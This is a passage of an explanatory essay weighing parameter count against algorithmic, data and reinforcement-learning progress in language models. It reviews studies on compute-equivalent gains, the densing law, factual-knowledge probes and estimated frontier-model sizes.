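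Two models can also have identical representations and give different answers, which matters more for the choice of objective. Suppose two language models represent a medical question identically, with one number for how likely a treatment is to work and another for how often people recommend it online. A model trained to predict forum posts will base its answer on the second number, and a model trained to give correct advice will use the first. Every similarity measure described here would give the two representations a perfect score, although one model gives bad advice.

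If large networks do converge, developers could worry less about which pretraining objective they use, because the network would learn the useful information whichever they chose. They would still need a later objective that trains the network to use the right part of that information.

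## How much recent progress came from size

Further training with the right objective can improve a model more than making it a hundred times larger. GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out, for example by following a question with more questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 models to imitate answers that contractors had written, then to produce answers that a reward model predicted the contractors would like. The contractors preferred answers from the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

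Size still helped under the new objective. InstructGPT with 175 billion parameters beat the original GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons, a wider margin than the small version of InstructGPT achieved.

An improvement on some measure is equivalent to an increase in size only if increasing size also improves that measure. GPT-3 was not trained to follow instructions, so the contractors might not have liked a GPT-3 ten times larger any better. The result therefore doesn't show that instruction training is equivalent to having 135 times as many parameters.

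### Converting an improvement into size

Held-out loss is such a measure. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the predicted loss for a network with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens is 1.82 + 0.356 + 0.354 = 2.53. The 0.356 is due to the network's limited size and the 0.354 to the limited text. Suppose a better optimiser and changes to the layers lower the loss to 2.43.

A developer using the old recipe could get the same result from size alone by cutting the size term from 0.356 to 0.256, which would take (0.356/0.256)^(1/0.348), or about 2.6 times as many parameters. If the developer enlarged the network and the training text together, each would have to grow 1.53-fold, which would take 1.53² ≈ 2.3 times the compute. Researchers call this multiple of compute the **compute-equivalent gain**.

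The conversion assumes that the formula holds at the larger size, that both recipes were tuned equally carefully, and that both losses come from the same text split into the same tokens. It also applies only at the scale where it was measured. Chinchilla's size term is 0.08, so if the new recipe also lowered Chinchilla's loss by 0.10, no number of extra parameters could match that improvement.

Most estimates of progress assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that the proportion may grow with the compute budget.

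### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted Chinchilla's formula but let parameters and tokens count for more each year. They replaced the number of parameters, N, with N × e^(gt), where t is time in years and g is a fitted rate, and adjusted the number of tokens in the same way. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

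Better methods added up to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of models and divided the improvement from one to the other among four causes, averaging over the orders in which the causes could be added.

| Comparison | More parameters | More data | Better use of parameters | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
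| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

This is the best numerical evidence for the importance of parameter count, which was the largest single cause of lower loss from 2018 to GPT-3. But methods improved as budgets grew, so the statistics cannot separate their effects cleanly, and Ho and colleagues never directly observed a gain anywhere near 22,000. Their model also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, which Anson Ho himself calls clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

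Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed modern improvements from a small Transformer one at a time, including those to its activation function, normalisation and optimiser. Most of these had each saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes, including the switch from an LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

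The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The Transformer's loss fell with a steeper exponent as compute increased, while the other changes they tested mostly did not affect the exponent.

Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the total gain is a factor of about 3,360. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, Chinchilla's division of compute between parameters and text for 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6. With a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only a factor of 20.

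If this is right, the question of whether size or design contributed more has no single answer, because most of the better design's benefit appears only in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress so far has helped large training runs more than small ones. Epoch AI is more cautious, because the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations and the extrapolation goes to about 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues concede that nobody has tuned LSTMs at scale as thoroughly as Transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap.

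Estimates of progress also depend on the baseline. A mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, is about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at any scale. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts networks would seem to get 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but would show no improvement when compared with ordinary Transformers of the same date.

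### Better data

Estimates like Ho's count better training text as better methods. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better text accounts for most of the progress credited to methods, because developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and machine-written text aimed at the skills they want.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han took a published model recipe and a public collection of text from each stage between 2019 and 2025, and trained networks on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Because loss on different texts is not comparable, they scored the networks on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Newer text improved the scores as much as 12.0 times the compute would have, and newer model recipes as much as 3.7 times.

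The two gains seem to overlap. Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times over six years, well short of the 44 times (12.0 × 3.7) expected if the gains were independent. They also warn that careful filtering may matter less for larger networks, as Apple's experiments with matched text suggested. They think newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment at this scale cannot measure.

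In Epoch AI's review, Ho's own best guess is that better software of all kinds now cuts the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He doubts that new algorithms explain this, because at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and the two designs are not that different.

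### Small models that beat large ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker collected cases of small models outperforming large ones in her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. Her examples, which Dubach recounts in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, include Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters beating Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion beating BLOOM with 176 billion. Hooker found the same trend over two years of submissions to a public leaderboard of open models.

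Longer training on the same sort of text cannot explain why Llama-3 8B beat Falcon. Llama trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, but the refitted Chinchilla formula still predicts a lower loss for Falcon, 1.93 against 2.02. By the same formula, a network of 8 billion parameters would get no lower than 1.99 even with unlimited text. The remaining explanations are better text, a better training recipe, and the possibility that the tests favour newer models.

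A small model can also make up for its size by making more attempts. With the computation a large model uses to write one program, it can write several and keep one that passes the tests. *The Larger the Better?* (2024) found that smaller models using this method could match or beat larger ones at writing code with the same computing budget.

Defenders of scaling answer that these comparisons mix models from different years and developers. Within one family, the larger model usually performs better. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes open models that Alibaba pretrained on the same 36 trillion tokens. On the MMLU exam questions, the base models scored 52.8% with 0.6 billion parameters, 76.9% with 8 billion, 83.6% with 32 billion and 87.8% with 235 billion. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* also found that larger models produced more original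 associations after controlling for family, though each increase in size added less.

A developer with a fixed training recipe and money to spare should expect a larger model to be better. But parameter count is not a reliable way to choose between a large model from 2023 and a small one from 2026.

### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly small models catch up. They trained a series of reference models and worked out how large a reference model would have to be to match a given model's test scores. A model's **capability density** is

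ρ = (size of the matching reference model) / (actual size)

MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral about four months after Mistral's release, so its density, or capability per parameter, was almost three times as high. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports that the highest density among the 51 open models in the published version of the study doubled about every 3.5 months from February 2023 to April 2025. At that pace, a model with 6.5 billion parameters would match one with 70 billion within a year.

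Part of this comes from how density is defined. The calculation assumes that the reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a model trained on more text counts as denser even if nothing else improves. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a network with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with 23 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion, so longer training alone would give it a density of 2.9.

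The law also fails for facts that can't be worked out by reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 questions about such facts, such as the year an obscure museum opened. Better methods can fit a skill into fewer parameters, but a model still has to store each of these facts.

Among 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, size explained 91% of the variation in factual knowledge scores, and ten times the parameters added about 16 percentage points. From September 2023 to June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They would have risen by 1.29 points a month if factual knowledge had followed the densing law.

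### How large the leading models are

The leading closed laboratories do not publish their models' parameter counts, so Li used the same relationship to estimate them. Even the commonly cited figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is an outside estimate.

An open model's size can be counted from its weights, but a mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts. Its **total** parameters are all the weights it stores, and its **active** parameters are those it uses for a given token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. The largest open model in Li's sample, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion total parameters.

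Total parameters and active parameters (those used for each token) affect performance differently. In *Switch Transformers* (2021), William Fedus and colleagues at Google expanded a small Transformer into a mixture of experts with over 30 times as many total parameters but the same compute per token. The expanded model scored 6.2 points higher than the original on trivia questions answered from memory, but 2.7 points lower on a set of hard science questions. Li also found that total parameters predicted factual knowledge better than active parameters did.

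Li's estimates therefore concern total size. They reveal nothing about active parameters.

| Model | Estimated total parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 trillion | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

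The ranges are wide, and above 1 trillion parameters the curve is based on only two open models. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably much too low, because the newer Opus models decline to answer more often and a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. As a rough check, GPT-4's score of 68.6% corresponds to about 620 billion parameters on Li's curve, which is a third of the usual estimate and only just within the margin of error.

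Size has not grown steadily. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated that models grew more than ten-thousandfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, but that the leading models of late 2024 were about ten times smaller than GPT-4. These smaller models were more capable, so something other than parameter count drove progress between GPT-4 and late 2024. Growth may have resumed since then. GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 stored no more facts than GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 stored considerably more, which Li interprets as a real increase in size.

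### What reinforcement learning added

Since late 2024, much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which changes a model's weights without adding any. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o with o1 showed a large gain from this training at the same pretraining loss. More recently, according to TMTPost's *从数参数到算算力*, an article labelled as AI-generated, Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, said that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, with 753 billion total and 40 billion active parameters. After a further month of reinforcement learning, its score on a combined index of tests rose from 53 to 60.

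The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that most of these gains come from longer reasoning. In his analysis, reinforcement learning improves a model's answers somewhat at a fixed length of reasoning, but improves them much more by teaching the model to make good use of a chain of thought perhaps 30 times longer. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer, whereas a developer pays for training only once.

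Ord estimated the rates from OpenAI's published charts for o1 and o3. On a mathematics competition, using 100 times more computation per answer typically raised scores from about 20% to 80%. Increasing the reinforcement learning by the same factor raised them only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He estimated that a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 requires 100 times more pretraining or a million times more reinforcement learning.

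Early increases in reinforcement learning nevertheless added little to total training compute, because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that companies had nearly reached this point and that, with pretraining also stalled, they might no longer be able to turn more training compute into more intelligence.

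His slopes come from a few charts, one of which has no numbers on its horizontal axis. A percentage score is also a poor unit for comparing gains. Millidge noted in August 2026 that there was still no widely accepted public scaling law for reinforcement learning.

Ord's forecast also depended on pretraining having stalled, but Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026. Proofs of major open conjectures followed over the next few months. He may still be right about cost, but outsiders cannot check because companies do not publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning.

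The little public evidence on size suggests that larger models gain more from reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that it raised DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter base model from 15.6% to 71.0% on a mathematics competition, while a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba reached only 47.0% after similar training. The two models had different pretraining, so size may not fully explain the gap. The smaller model reached 72.6% when it was instead trained to imitate R1, the finished version of the larger model, so at that size imitating a strong model worked better than reinforcement learning.

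In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to the gains from reinforcement learning. A large mixture-of-experts model levelled off at a much higher score than a model with 8 billion parameters, and it passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. These models also differed in more than size, but if the pattern holds, parameters and reinforcement learning complement each other. Dividing the credit between them would then be as artificial as dividing it between the Transformer and the compute budgets that made it effective.

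### Marcus, Millidge and the defenders of scaling

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that scaling will not lead to general intelligence, and that researchers should combine networks with symbolic reasoning and explicit models of the world. In an early 2026 post, *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, he cites two disappointments. Meta's latest model was good but not what Mark Zuckerberg had hoped for, and Elon Musk had admitted that xAI needed rebuilding from the foundations.

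These examples are weak evidence, since a company can spend heavily and fail because of its data, staff or management, and other companies succeeded with similar budgets. Later results are hard to reconcile with the idea that large networks had reached a dead end. Marcus has a stronger case if he means that enlarging networks trained only to predict text was not enough. The successful systems of 2026 also rely on reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and many use ordinary programs such as code interpreters and proof checkers. They partly resemble the hybrid he asked for, although a very large network is still at their centre.

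Millidge agrees that models improve when they are larger and better trained. But he argues that scaling "has played a relatively small part" in recent progress, if scaling means what Kaplan and Chinchilla measured, which was adding parameters and more text of the same kind. He notes that nobody pretrains that way on plain web text any more. He thinks small models now surpass the much larger models of a few years ago because their training text is much closer to what people test.

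The evidence since GPT-4 mostly supports his account, including the shrinking models of 2024, Hooker's examples and the experiments by Patel and Han. But he overstates his case for the years before GPT-4. Ho and colleagues estimate that added parameters and text account for over 90% of the improvement from the first Transformers to GPT-3. His account also fits skills better than knowledge, which still depends on size as much as it did in 2023.

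Some leading advocates of scaling have changed their emphasis. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said an age of research would follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Others, like Amodei, defend the broader claim that progress comes from putting more compute and data into methods that can use them. That claim fits 2026 well, since base models improved quickly again and reinforcement learning on top of them brought further gains.

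They support the claim about parameters much less strongly, because the developers of the strongest models have not disclosed how large those models are, and Li's estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. OpenAI and Anthropic could settle part of the question by publishing the sizes of a few of their models to go with the pretraining losses they have already released.
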